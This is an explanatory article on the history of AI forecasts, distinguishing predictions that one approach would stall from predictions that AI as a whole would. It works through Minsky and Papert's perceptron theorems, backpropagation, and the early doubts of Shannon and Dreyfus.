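# Predictions that one approach to AI would stall and predictions that AI itself would stall

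## What a prediction of a stall says

Researchers have tried several approaches to building artificial intelligence (AI) since the field got its name from a 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College. For nearly as long, people, many of them researchers, have predicted that the work would stall. Some meant one approach, such as writing out rules by hand, and others meant AI as a whole. A common reading of this history is that the narrow predictions often came true while the broad ones kept failing. Checking that reading requires knowing what each forecaster claimed, which is often hard to determine.

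One sceptic in the 1960s could have predicted that programs made of hand-written rules would not understand ordinary language, and another that no machine ever would. It would have been hard to tell the two sceptics apart at the time, since both would have pointed to the same clumsy programs. The difference appears only when somebody builds a machine in some other way and it does understand ordinary language. The second sceptic was then wrong, but the first may still be right.

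An approach is a family of AI systems that share a basic way of working. An approach, or the whole field, stalls when it stops improving at a stated ability, or fails to reach it, over a stated period. A paradigm-bound forecast is a prediction that one named approach will stall, and it doesn't cover other approaches. A field-wide forecast is a prediction that no approach will reach the stated ability, by some date or ever.

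### The four parts of a forecast

Any prediction of a stall has a scope, a target ability, a time horizon and some grounds, but forecasters often leave one or more of these unstated.

A forecast's scope is the set of systems it covers, which can range from one design to every possible machine. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) takes an example of the widest scope from physics. The law of conservation of energy amounts to a prediction that no perpetual-motion machine will ever work, and that prediction has held up. The paper also quotes an unnamed Boeing engineer who said of the 247, a plane that held ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built." That forecast was just as broad, since it covered every plane by any maker for all time, but it evidently had weaker grounds.

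The target ability is the task or level of performance that the machines will supposedly not reach. "Understand ordinary language" is a bad target because two people can watch the same machine and disagree about whether it understands. In 1966, an American advisory committee used a target that is easier to check. According to Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, the committee reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Anyone can test a machine on this by giving it a physics paper and reading the translation.

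The wording of the target can greatly change how much a prediction rules out. Bruce Edmonds (2009) built on the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which compare search methods across all possible problems, to show that no intelligence outperforms every other in every circumstance. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, this doesn't stop a program from doing better than any human in any situation a human would ever meet. Edmonds's result covers all machines for all time, but its target is so demanding that it excludes hardly any future that people had in mind.

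The horizon is the date up to which the forecast applies. A forecast with no date, taken strictly, means "never". Many forecasters choose something in between, such as the committee's "immediate prospect", and some give a horizon too wide to be useful. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, guessed in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years".

That leaves the grounds, the reasons for expecting a stall. They are mostly of four sorts: proof, observed difficulty, philosophical argument and trend.

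A proof is the strongest basis for predicting a stall. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple versions of neural networks cannot do certain things. Such a proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, so extending the conclusion to a larger or differently built network requires another reason.

The 1966 committee observed a difficulty, which was that nobody had a working translator. That is evidence about the systems of 1966, and predicting how the systems of 1976 will perform also takes a judgement about how fundamental the difficulty is. Armstrong and colleagues find that many predictions by AI experts have similar gaps, which the experts must fill with their own judgement. They don't dismiss predictions for this reason, since judgement may be the best tool available. But they warn that experts judge badly when they get little feedback,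 and people who forecast AI get very little.

Philosophical arguments start from what machines or minds are in general, so they tend to produce very broad forecasts with no date. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own "Gödel sentence", a statement that a formal system can express about itself but cannot prove. Armstrong and colleagues observe that Lucas's argument puts no limit on how well an intelligent machine might perform, so it doesn't specify an ability that AI will fail to reach. The nearest testable prediction they could derive from it was that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AIs, which is much weaker than "AI is impossible".

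A trend can also point to a stall, because new technologies tend to follow an S-shaped growth curve that rises and then flattens at maturity. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), an American survey of forecasting methods, includes techniques for fitting such curves to past data to predict when a product is nearing maturity and a new technology is likely to replace it. In such a forecast, one technology levels off while the capability keeps growing by other means. Some forecasters therefore draw an "envelope", a single line that touches the curve of each successive technology in turn. MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* explains this method for business readers. A flattening S-curve supports a prediction that one approach to AI will stall, but the envelope would have to flatten to support a prediction that AI as a whole will.

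*Technological Forecasting* (Fleisher and Bensoussan, 2007) gives a similar checklist for technology forecasts in general, taken from Joseph Martino's work of 1983: a time horizon, a specific technology, some parameters of that technology, and the probability of the outcome. The first three items roughly correspond to horizon, scope and target ability, though "a specific technology" fits a forecast about one paradigm much better than a claim about every machine that anyone could build. Martino includes a probability where the scheme above includes grounds. Both would be useful, but people who predict stalls seldom give a probability, and a later reader usually has only their reasons to go on.

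### Scope against horizon

Predictions of a stall fall into four groups, depending on their scope and horizon. The predictions in this grid come from an imaginary forecaster writing in 1970, and all concern the same ability, translating a novel well enough for a publisher to print it.

| | By a date | Never |
|---|---|---|
| **One approach** | "No program made of hand-written rules will translate a publishable novel before 1990." | "No program made of hand-written rules will ever translate a publishable novel." |
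| **Every approach** | "No machine of any kind will translate a publishable novel before 1990." | "No machine of any kind will ever translate a publishable novel." |

Suppose that the first machine translation of a novel to be published comes out in 2020, and that the program behind it learned from examples. This disproves the forecast that no machine would ever do the job, but not the forecast that no machine would do it before 1990, which was confirmed when that year arrived. The same two forecasts about programs built from hand-written rules both still stand, because this program did not use such rules.

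A prediction that something will not happen before 1990 can be judged true or false when 1990 arrives, but a prediction that it will never happen can only be refuted or remain open, unless someone proves it. "No machine ever" is also the easiest of the four to refute, because a single success by any machine in any year is enough.

A forecast about the whole field is hard to date because it depends partly on whether someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that yield to "grind", meaning steady work and resources, from problems that need "insight", meaning a new and unexpected idea. People can predict grind fairly well, but insight is harder to predict. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century and still haven't proved. It is hard to see how anyone could predict the year of the proof. A forecaster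 who doubts that hand-written rules will succeed by 1990 has to judge how far steady work on a known method will go. If the forecaster doubts that any method will succeed by then, they also have to judge whether somebody will think of something new in the next twenty years.

### The approaches in rough order

Symbolic AI dominated the early decades of AI. Its programs work on explicit symbols according to rules that people write. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd described in 1971, had symbols for "red", "block" and "pick up", and could respond suitably to an order to pick up a big red block. People later nicknamed the approach "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI.

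Perceptrons are almost as old, dating from the late 1950s. A perceptron is a network with one layer of adjustable weights, which it learns from examples. It adds up the weighted evidence and compares the sum with a threshold.

Expert systems, symbolic programs that apply many if-then rules taken from human specialists, boomed in the 1980s. R1, the first commercial success, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to the textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes.

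Statistical methods, in which a program takes its knowledge from counts over large collections of data, spread from about 1990. A statistical language model, for example, learns from text how likely each word is in its context. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, became the main approach to speech and image recognition in the early 2010s. Large language models (LLMs), very large neural networks that engineers train first to predict text, followed towards the end of that decade. The newest systems are reasoning models, which are LLMs trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Whether reasoning models still count as LLMs matters a good deal when judging forecasts of what LLMs cannot do.

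A successor approach is one that takes over progress on a task after another approach stalls. The boundary between the two can be unclear. Expert systems are a form of symbolic AI, and deep learning grew out of the perceptron by adding layers. LLMs are a form of deep learning, but they also meet the definition of a statistical language model, because they learn how likely each word is in its context. Somebody in 1995 might have predicted that statistical language models would never write a decent essay. Whether that prediction covered LLMs depends on where one thinks the approach ends.

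### Where an approach ends

People define an approach to AI in at least three ways: by a formal class of machines, by mechanism, or by the research community that pursues it.

A formal class is defined in mathematics or logic. Examples are "networks with one layer of adjustable weights" and the much broader "digital computers". Anyone can check whether a system fits the definition, and proving a limit requires a boundary this exact. However, the class may not match what people care about. Adding one layer of adjustable weights takes a network out of the perceptron class, even if the two networks look alike to the engineers who build them.

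A boundary by mechanism groups systems by how they work, such as by manipulating symbols under hand-written rules. Most forecasters probably have something like this in mind, because their reasons for expecting trouble are usually about the mechanism, for example that the rules run out or that there are too many exceptions to write down. The boundary becomes vague when a system mixes two mechanisms.

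If an approach is defined by its community, it includes whatever a certain group of researchers builds, publishes and teaches. This is the loosest of the three boundaries, and it suits historians and funders, who deal with people. A community can change its methods and keep its name, so an approach defined this way may outlast the mechanism it started with.

Writers often use two of these at once. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, formulate a prediction that the proponents of GOFAI credit understanding to "simple symbolic manipulation machines" and "will not succeed with their approach". The proponents are a community, and symbol manipulation is a mechanism. This did no harm in 1980 because the community and the mechanism more or less coincided.

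A case in which all three come apart is easy to construct. Suppose an engineer builds a filter for junk mail. She writes 300 small tests by hand, among them "the message mentions a lottery", "the subject line is in capitals" and "the sender is in the address book". Each test gives 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. A program then learns a weight for each test from a large pile of mail that people have already sorted. To judge a new message, the filter computes

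$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{300}x_{300},$$

where the $x$'s are the results of the tests and the $w$'s are the weights, and it throws the message out if the sum exceeds a threshold. Say the lottery test has a weight of 2.0, the capitals test 1.1 and the address-book test −3.5, and the threshold is 2.5. A stranger who writes in capitals about a lottery scores 3.1, and the filter discards the message. If a friend sends the same message, it scores −0.4 and gets through.

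This filter is formally a perceptron, with one layer of adjustable weights, a sum and a threshold. It can also be called a rule-based program because of how it works, since the engineer wrote down every feature of a message that it can detect. If approaches are defined by research community, the filter may belong to neither. For example, the engineer might have trained as a statistician and presented the filter at a conference on statistical methods for sorting text, where the audience counted it as another success for their own field.

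Suppose a forecaster had said that rule-based programs would never catch 99 per cent of junk mail, and this filter does. If mechanism marks the boundary, the forecast has failed. If formal class or community marks it, the forecast still stands, because the filter is a perceptron or a piece of statistics. Even the mechanism is open to argument, since someone could reply that the filter's success comes mostly from its learned weights. The engineer could test this by setting all the weights to the same size and seeing how much worse the filter gets, but the result wouldn't settle what the forecaster had meant by "rule-based". A forecaster who picks the boundary after seeing the result can present a failed forecast as a correct one.

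### How Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh sort predictions

Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including claims of impossibility, and divide predictions into four types. The first type, timelines and outcome predictions, gives dates for milestones, for example that a machine will pass Alan Turing's test of human-like conversation by 2000. Scenarios are conditional, such as that many people will lose their jobs if a human-level AI arrives that costs little to run and can be copied at will. Plans are conditional on somebody carrying out a particular project, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. The fourth type, "issues and metastatements", covers problems with "(some or all) approaches to AI", outright impossibility results, and claims about the field as a whole.

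Most famous predictions of a stall fall into that last type. Its phrase "some or all" covers both forecasts about one approach and forecasts about the whole field, so the scheme's labels can't be used to count which kind did better. This is not a fault in the scheme, which was meant to help people assess predictions of every sort.

Armstrong and colleagues' case studies put a prediction about one research programme and a prediction about digital computers in general under the same heading, "issues and metastatements". They file the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 paper "Alchemy and AI" there. On their reading, Dreyfus held that progress on digital computers was near its limit, and he recommended thinking in the long run about "non-digital automata". His claim therefore covered much more than hand-written rules, but not every possible machine. They also file John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room"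 paper there, as well as under scenarios. Searle argued that a computer running a program could behave exactly as a human does and still understand nothing, which places no limit on what machines can do. But from the intuitions around the argument, Armstrong and colleagues extract the forecast that proponents of GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI") will not succeed with their approach, and this forecast applies only to that approach.

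Their types roughly separate predictions by horizon. "No machine before 1990" would presumably go with the timelines and "no machine ever" with the issues, so the scheme distinguishes the columns of the grid above but not its rows. They also report statistics from a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline for the development of AI. Excluding predictions beyond 2100, the standard deviation of the predicted dates is 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. These statistics describe when people expected AI to arrive, and they don't show whether people who expected a particular method to fail made better predictions.

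Their advice on how to read a prediction is more useful here. They go by the words as first published and disregard the author's later clarifications. Dreyfus said afterwards that he had never claimed AI achievements were impossible, but they set this aside because his 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit. They also warn against making a prediction stronger or weaker than it was, and note that Schopenhauer's manual on winning arguments begins by advising readers to stretch the opponent's claim and shrink their own. With forecasts of a stall, people usually stretch or shrink the scope. Critics may later remember a sceptic's complaint about "these programs" as a complaint about all programs, and a sceptic who did mean all programs may be tempted to remember criticizing only some.

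## Single-layer networks and the limits proved in 1969

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved limits on simple neural networks and also guessed that a wider class of networks would disappoint. Later accounts often treat the guess as part of the proof, as if the book had shown that neural networks could not work. The theorems still hold, but the guess did badly because it extended beyond the simple networks that the theorems covered.

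### How a perceptron computes and learns

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed the perceptron as a model of the brain, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) proposed that a nervous system stores what it has seen as altered connections, not as pictures, so that a familiar stimulus tends to set off the response it set off before.

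His machine starts with a retina of sensory points, each on or off, which feed a set of association units. Each association unit takes input from points scattered at random over the retina. Some of these inputs push the unit towards firing and others hold it back, and it fires if their sum reaches a threshold. The association units feed the response units, and the machine gives the response with the stronger total input.

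Training changes only the last step. Each association unit has an adjustable "value" that sets how strongly it affects the responses. In the most efficient version, a reward raises the values of active units feeding a response that is on and lowers the values of active units feeding a response that is off. A punishment does the reverse. The wiring from the retina never changes, so this is a one-layer network even though signals pass through two sets of connections.

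The textbook form of the learning rule is simpler and corrects the machine only after a mistake. A single unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$ and 0 otherwise. If it outputs 0 where the answer is 1, the rule adds 1 to the weight of each input equal to 1 and lowers the threshold $\theta$ by 1. If it outputs 1 where the answer is 0, the rule subtracts 1 from those weights and raises the threshold by 1. For example, the unit can learn "or" by starting with both weights and the threshold at 0 and cycling through the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) in that order. After four corrections, both weights are 1, the threshold is 0, and the unit makes no more mistakes. A convergence theorem guarantees that if any setting of the weights and threshold gets every example right, the rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections.

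According to *The Perceptron*, an article in the Indian Institute of Science's magazine, the US Navy presented the perceptron in 1958 as a thinking machine, and Rosenblatt expected it to come closer to the human brain than any other technology. His paper reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed the main predictions of his theory. He calculated that, when stimuli fall into classes of similar items, the machine could correctly classify items it had never encountered, and that adding association units could bring its accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect. Other theorists, including Minsky, had built models of the brain out of logical switches, and Rosenblatt wrote that refining their principles "can never account for biological intelligence".

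That was a paradigm-bound forecast with no date, and Rosenblatt made another in the same paper, about the perceptron itself. The machine could learn to name the colour of a stimulus on the left and the shape of one on the right. But he found that a command like "Name the object left of the square", which depends on a relationship between two things, was generally too difficult for it. He thought the task called for some system "more advanced in principle than the perceptron". Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, published this limit eleven years before Minsky and Papert published theirs, but he had no proof.

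### Why one threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. For the two-input unit above to compute it, the weights and the threshold would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each possible input:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0)\to 0:&\quad 0 \le \theta\\
(1,0)\to 1:&\quad w_1 > \theta\\
(0,1)\to 1:&\quad w_2 > \theta\\
(1,1)\to 0:&\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
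\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. The last line requires the opposite, so no such weights exist. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square. The unit divides them with a straight line, and no straight line separates one diagonally opposite pair from the other.

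More training doesn't help. If the learning rule runs on exclusive-or with the same starting values and input order, the unit gets all four inputs wrong in every round from the third on, and it ends each of those rounds with weights of 0 and −1 and a threshold of −1.

Two more units solve the problem. The first, $h_1$, is 1 when $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$ (an "or"), and the second, $h_2$, is 1 when $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$ (an "and"). The output unit fires when $h_1 - h_2 > 0.5$.

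| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All of this was known in 1969. Minsky and Papert note that one could build a universal computer entirely out of threshold units. The network in the table counts as a perceptron by their definition, which allows a first stage of fixed units in front of the weighted sum. Rosenblatt's machine had such a stage, and it could have learned exclusive-or if one of its association units happened to fire only when both inputs were on. The popular story that exclusive-or defeated the perceptron is therefore true only of a threshold unit that works directly on the raw inputs. Minsky and Papert studied the more general question of how much of the input the first-stage units must take in as the problem gets bigger.

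### The order of a predicate

Their problems are mostly about figures drawn on a grid of points, $R$. A predicate is a statement about a figure $X$ that is either true or false, such as "X is a circle". A perceptron first computes a set of simpler "partial predicates", $\varphi$, and then declares the statement true when

$$\sum_{\varphi} a_\varphi\,\varphi(X) > \theta.$$

The weights $a_\varphi$ and the threshold can take any values, but the partial predicates are fixed. A perceptron has order at most $k$ if none of its partial predicates depends on more than $k$ points. The order of a predicate is the smallest $k$ for which a perceptron of order at most $k$ can compute it.

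Some predicates that look hard have a low order. A perceptron can decide whether a figure is convex, for example, by looking at no more than three points at a time. A figure fails to be convex exactly when some point outside it lies on the line between two points inside it. The perceptron can therefore have one partial predicate for each triplet of points on a line, which fires if the outer two are in the figure and the middle one is not. If each partial predicate has a weight of −1 and the threshold is −1, the sum exceeds the threshold only when none of them fires. Exclusive-or has order 2, because $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, and the product $x_1x_2$ depends on both points.

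Exclusive-or is the two-point case of parity, the question whether an odd number of points is on. With three points the sum becomes

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) + 4x_1x_2x_3,$$

which needs a product of all three. Minsky and Papert proved that the pattern never ends: the order of parity on a grid always equals the number of points in the grid, so at least one partial predicate has to depend on every point.

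The proof begins by rewriting any perceptron of order $k$ so that each partial predicate is a "mask", a product of at most $k$ inputs that equals 1 when all of them are on. Shuffling the points doesn't change the parity of a figure, so a perceptron that computes parity will still do so after one averages its weights over every possible shuffle. In the averaged version all masks of the same size have the same weight. If $b_i$ is the weight for masks of size $i$, a figure with $m$ points on produces the sum

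$$f(m) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} b_i\binom{m}{i},$$

because it contains $\binom{m}{i}$ masks of size $i$. This is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $k$. To get parity right, $f$ must be above the threshold when $m$ is 1, at or below it when $m$ is 2, above it again at 3, and so on up to the size of the grid. It therefore has to cross a level just above the threshold as many times as there are points. A polynomial of degree $k$ can cross a level at most $k$ times, so $k$ must be at least the number of points.

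Even a perceptron with all the masks it needs learns parity slowly. The weights in the three-point formula are 1, −2 and 4, and the largest weight doubles with each point added to the grid. On 20 points, the mask that covers the whole grid needs a weight of at least $2^{19}$, or 524,288. A perceptron that starts with all its weights at zero and changes each by at most 1 per correction therefore needs at least that many corrections, about half as many as there are figures on the grid. For this reason Minsky and Papert thought little of the convergence theorem's guarantee that a perceptron will eventually find correct weights if they exist. A machine that tried every possible setting of its weights would also find a correct one eventually, and they wanted to know how much faster a perceptron learns.

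Minsky and Papert's other main result concerns connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. They first consider perceptrons in which each partial predicate depends only on points within a circle of some fixed diameter. Figures made of three long parallel bars are enough to show that such a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is connected. Suppose that at each end of the bars a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. If both links go to the top bar, the bottom bar is separate and the figure is in two pieces. If both go to the bottom bar, the top bar is separate. If one link goes to the top bar and the other to the bottom bar, all three bars are connected.

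If the bars are long enough, no partial predicate depends on points at both ends. When both links go to the top, the figure is in two pieces, so the weighted sum minus the threshold is some $s \le 0$. Moving only the left link to the bottom connects the figure and changes the sum by some amount $a$, so $s + a > 0$. Moving only the right link also connects the figure and changes the sum by some amount $b$, so $s + b > 0$. Moving both links changes the sum by $a + b$, because no partial predicate depends on both ends. Since $s \le 0$ and $s + b > 0$, $b$ is positive, and therefore $s + a + b$ is positive too. The perceptron then classifies the figure as connected when it is in two pieces. These are the same inequalities as for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure as the two inputs.

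The result also holds for perceptrons whose partial predicates can take points from anywhere on the grid, as long as the number of points each one uses is capped. Minsky and Papert showed that the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points on the grid, so any fixed cap is too low for a large enough grid. On a 100 by 100 grid whose edges wrap round, some partial predicates must depend on many hundreds of points.

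### Which machines the theorems cover

The theorems apply to machines with no loops, a first stage fixed in advance, and a single weighted sum that makes the decision. They also require a limit on how many points each partial predicate in the first stage can examine, or on how far apart those points can be. Without such a limit the theorems would be false, because one partial predicate could compute the whole answer and the weighted sum would pass it on.

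Other kinds of machine avoid these limits. The book describes a short serial (step-by-step) program that decides whether a figure is connected while storing only two grid locations. A two-layer network can compute parity when every hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output) takes input from all the points. The exclusive-or network in the table extends directly to $n$ points. It then has $n$ hidden units, which fire when more than 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on of the points are on, and their output weights alternate between +1 and −1.

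Adding layers also gets around the cap. Layers of small exclusive-or networks can find the parity of 16 points by pairing the points, then pairing the results, until one result remains. This takes 15 networks with 45 units in total, and no unit has more than two inputs. Minsky and Papert observed that a loop-free network with a cap at every layer can compute only predicates of finite order, so the theorems still limit deeper networks to some extent. But with a cap of $k$ points per unit and $d$ layers, the output can depend on up to $k^d$ points, which grows exponentially with $d$. Researchers have since proved a similar limit for transformers, the network design behind LLMs.

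### The "sterile" extension

In the last chapter, on pages 231 and 232, Minsky and Papert see no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues, which they list as its linearity, learning theorem and simplicity, carry over to networks with many layers. They call it an important research problem to explain, or reject, "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and add that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for such networks.

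The passage is clearly worded as an opinion, and it concerns a different class of machine from the one in the theorems. It covers one approach, gives no date, and doesn't define failure. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology", and few others seem comparable, given that LLMs are networks of many layers. That verdict depends on reading "sterile" as useless in practice. On a milder reading, the two men were mathematicians complaining that there was nothing to prove. They worried about what they called "vacuous generality", meaning that a network with enough layers and no restrictions can compute anything, so a theory of it would be uninformative. The passage supports the milder reading to some extent, since the virtues it lists are largely mathematical, but the book also gives pessimistic practical advice.

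The prediction had some evidence behind it. By Minsky and Papert's count, perhaps as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and similar machines, with generally disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems became harder, and making them larger or running them longer usually didn't help much. Minsky and Papert concluded that learning at a useful speed requires a good deal of structure from the start. They approved of the checkers program by IBM researcher Arthur Samuel, which adjusted weights on features suited to the game, but saw little chance for a general-purpose perceptron whose first stage nobody had designed for the task. These conclusions were reasonable for the machines of the 1960s, but those machines learned in only one layer because nobody had a good way to train more, so their results showed little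 about what a network would do if all its layers could learn.

### How far the book caused the decline

Work on neural networks shrank after 1969, though it never stopped, and the field took nearly two decades to recover. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes the simple account that the book killed the field. In the official history, the 1969 proofs showed that the approach had to be abandoned. Olazaran argues that this reading became accepted because symbolic AI was becoming an established field with its own funding and authorities. At the time, researchers working on the networks interpreted the proofs quite differently. When neural networks returned in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

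Olazaran's earlier doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), sets out the theory behind this. When a scientific controversy closes, the winners' view comes to look self-evident, and it becomes harder for the losers to show that their arguments were plausible. He also argues that technical superiority can't explain why one side wins, because the controversy itself decides which side is superior. That is hard to accept for the theorems themselves, since no shift in funding or prestige would let a perceptron of order 5 compute parity on six points. It is much more convincing for many-layered networks, where there was no proof either way and readers had to rely on the judgement of two prominent people.

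The timing also counts against the simple account, since the disappointing results that Minsky and Papert describe came before their book. In *The Perceptron Controversy*, Yuxi Liu argues that the approach died in the 1960s because nobody could scale it up, and that it revived when a new training method made scaling possible. In the comments, a computer engineer objects that the hardware of the time would have been too expensive even with the right method. The reply is a rough calculation about TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that learned with a small neural network. Training it took about $2\times10^{13}$ arithmetic operations. Magnetic-core hardware of the 1960s might have managed $10^8$ a second, and at that rate training would have taken a little over two days. Nobody built such a machine, so the estimate can't settle much. If it is even roughly right, though, what the approach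 lacked was a way to train the hidden units, and the book is only partly to blame for that.

### Backpropagation and the 1988 reply

The perceptron rule works by comparing the output unit's answer with the correct one. It cannot train hidden units, because the training data do not include correct answers for them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution, backpropagation. Others had derived it earlier, including Paul Werbos in a 1974 thesis.

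The method replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, usually $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. In a two-layer network the hidden units compute $h_j = \sigma\left(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i\right)$ and the output is $y = \sigma\left(\sum_j v_jh_j\right)$, with each threshold treated as the weight of an input that is always on. If the right answer is $t$ and the error is $E = \tfrac12(y-t)^2$, calculus gives the effect of each weight on the error:

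$$\delta = (y-t)\,y(1-y),\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial v_j} = \delta\,h_j,\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = \delta\,v_j\,h_j(1-h_j)\,x_i.$$

The quantity $\delta$ measures how much the output unit contributed to the error. The last formula passes a share of $\delta$ back to each hidden unit, in proportion to the weight $v_j$ that connects it to the output, which is why the method is called backpropagation. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats with another example. With more layers, the error is passed back through each of them in the same way.

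Rumelhart and his colleagues trained small networks on exclusive-or and parity, among other tasks, and declared Minsky and Papert's pessimism misplaced. Their method lacked the guarantee that Minsky and Papert had hoped someone might find, because a network that reduces its error step by step can get stuck with a poor setting of its weights. The 1969 book had warned of this problem for any rule that makes only local improvements, but in practice it mattered much less than Minsky and Papert had feared.

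Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 with an expanded edition, which kept the original text and added a prologue and an epilogue. They argued that people had missed the book's lesson and that history was repeating itself. The new networks had worked on small problems, they said, but nobody knew how well the training would work on large ones. The same year, Papert (1988) published an essay, *One AI or Many?*, in which he admits that he is not a neutral observer. He retells the standard history as a version of Snow White in which two daughter sciences of cybernetics, one natural and one artificial, compete for funding. The doubt about large problems failed as a forecast, as "sterile" had, since deep learning later succeeded on large problems with much larger networks.

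Minsky and Papert's work on parity, however, has held up well. Suppose a network must learn from examples to label strings of 30 random bits with the parity of some hidden subset of the positions. There are $2^{30}$ possible subsets, about a billion. The labels for any two of them agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. The part of a weight's gradient that depends on the hidden subset is the correlation between the labels and the network's sensitivity to that weight. Nothing can correlate noticeably with more than a few of a billion mutually uncorrelated labellings. For a typical subset, this part of the gradient is about 33,000 times smaller than the sensitivity, and random variation between batches of examples drowns it out. Small subsets are easier to find because there are fewer of them. A two-layer network can represent all of these parities, so the obstacle is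 training. A program that treats the examples as linear equations modulo 2 can usually recover the subset from little more than 30 strings.

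## Rule-based programs, Hubert Dreyfus and expert systems

Most AI researchers of the 1960s worked on symbolic AI, but a few people doubted early on that its rules and searches would get very far. One was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had attended the Dartmouth conference. He expected the computers of his day to run into trouble but thought a different kind of machine might do better.

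### Shannon and Pierce in 1961

Shannon explained his doubts in a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes at length. He accepted that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. But he said that imitating a machine is slow in practice, and that a programmer must first describe the machine in every detail, which nobody could do for the brain. Computers did long calculations easily but were poor at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. Shannon suspected that this was partly because of how they were built. One wrong connection could disrupt a computer, whereas the brain seemed to be wired partly at random and kept working with many faulty parts. A computer also did one small operation at a time, while a large share of the brain's neurons were active at once.

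Shannon concluded that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". Groups of components in such a machine would do each job together, so nobody would be able to say what a particular component was for. This is a fair description of trained neural networks, which now do both of the jobs he named. But these networks run as programs on digital chips, so Shannon was right about how the machine would be organised and wrong if he meant that digital computers would have to be replaced.

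In 1963 he expected heuristic programming, in which rules of thumb guide a search, to make "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets in the next decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The nets had a few thousand neurons at best, and the brain, by his count, had ten billion. His forecast about nerve nets roughly held, since they achieved little until backpropagation revived them in the mid-1980s. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came, but he also warned that forecasters tend to predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane. He left open whether AI as a whole would stall.

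John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, spoke on the same panel and was a little more sceptical. He said that he was no expert on computers and described some things they did badly. McCarthy objected that this picture was static because it treated current computers and practices as permanent. Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. Minsky then said it was possible that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. He was willing to bet that a 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live to see it.

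The question was a good one because Minsky's bet had no deadline and concerned what a machine could do with the right program, so he could not lose it however many bad programs were written. Muehlhauser cites the exchange as a case of famous optimists failing to persuade even a listener who claimed no expertise. He guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of study he might have shared the optimism himself. After more than 40, he thinks, he would probably have come closer to Shannon and Pierce's views, especially from 1965 on, when he could have read a much longer critique.

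### What Dreyfus claimed in 1965

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared the field's results with its promises in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. Eight years later no chess program could play even amateur chess, and the one Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had expected machines to prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they did not. Dreyfus saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation, where early success on simple tasks led to large claims and then diminishing returns.

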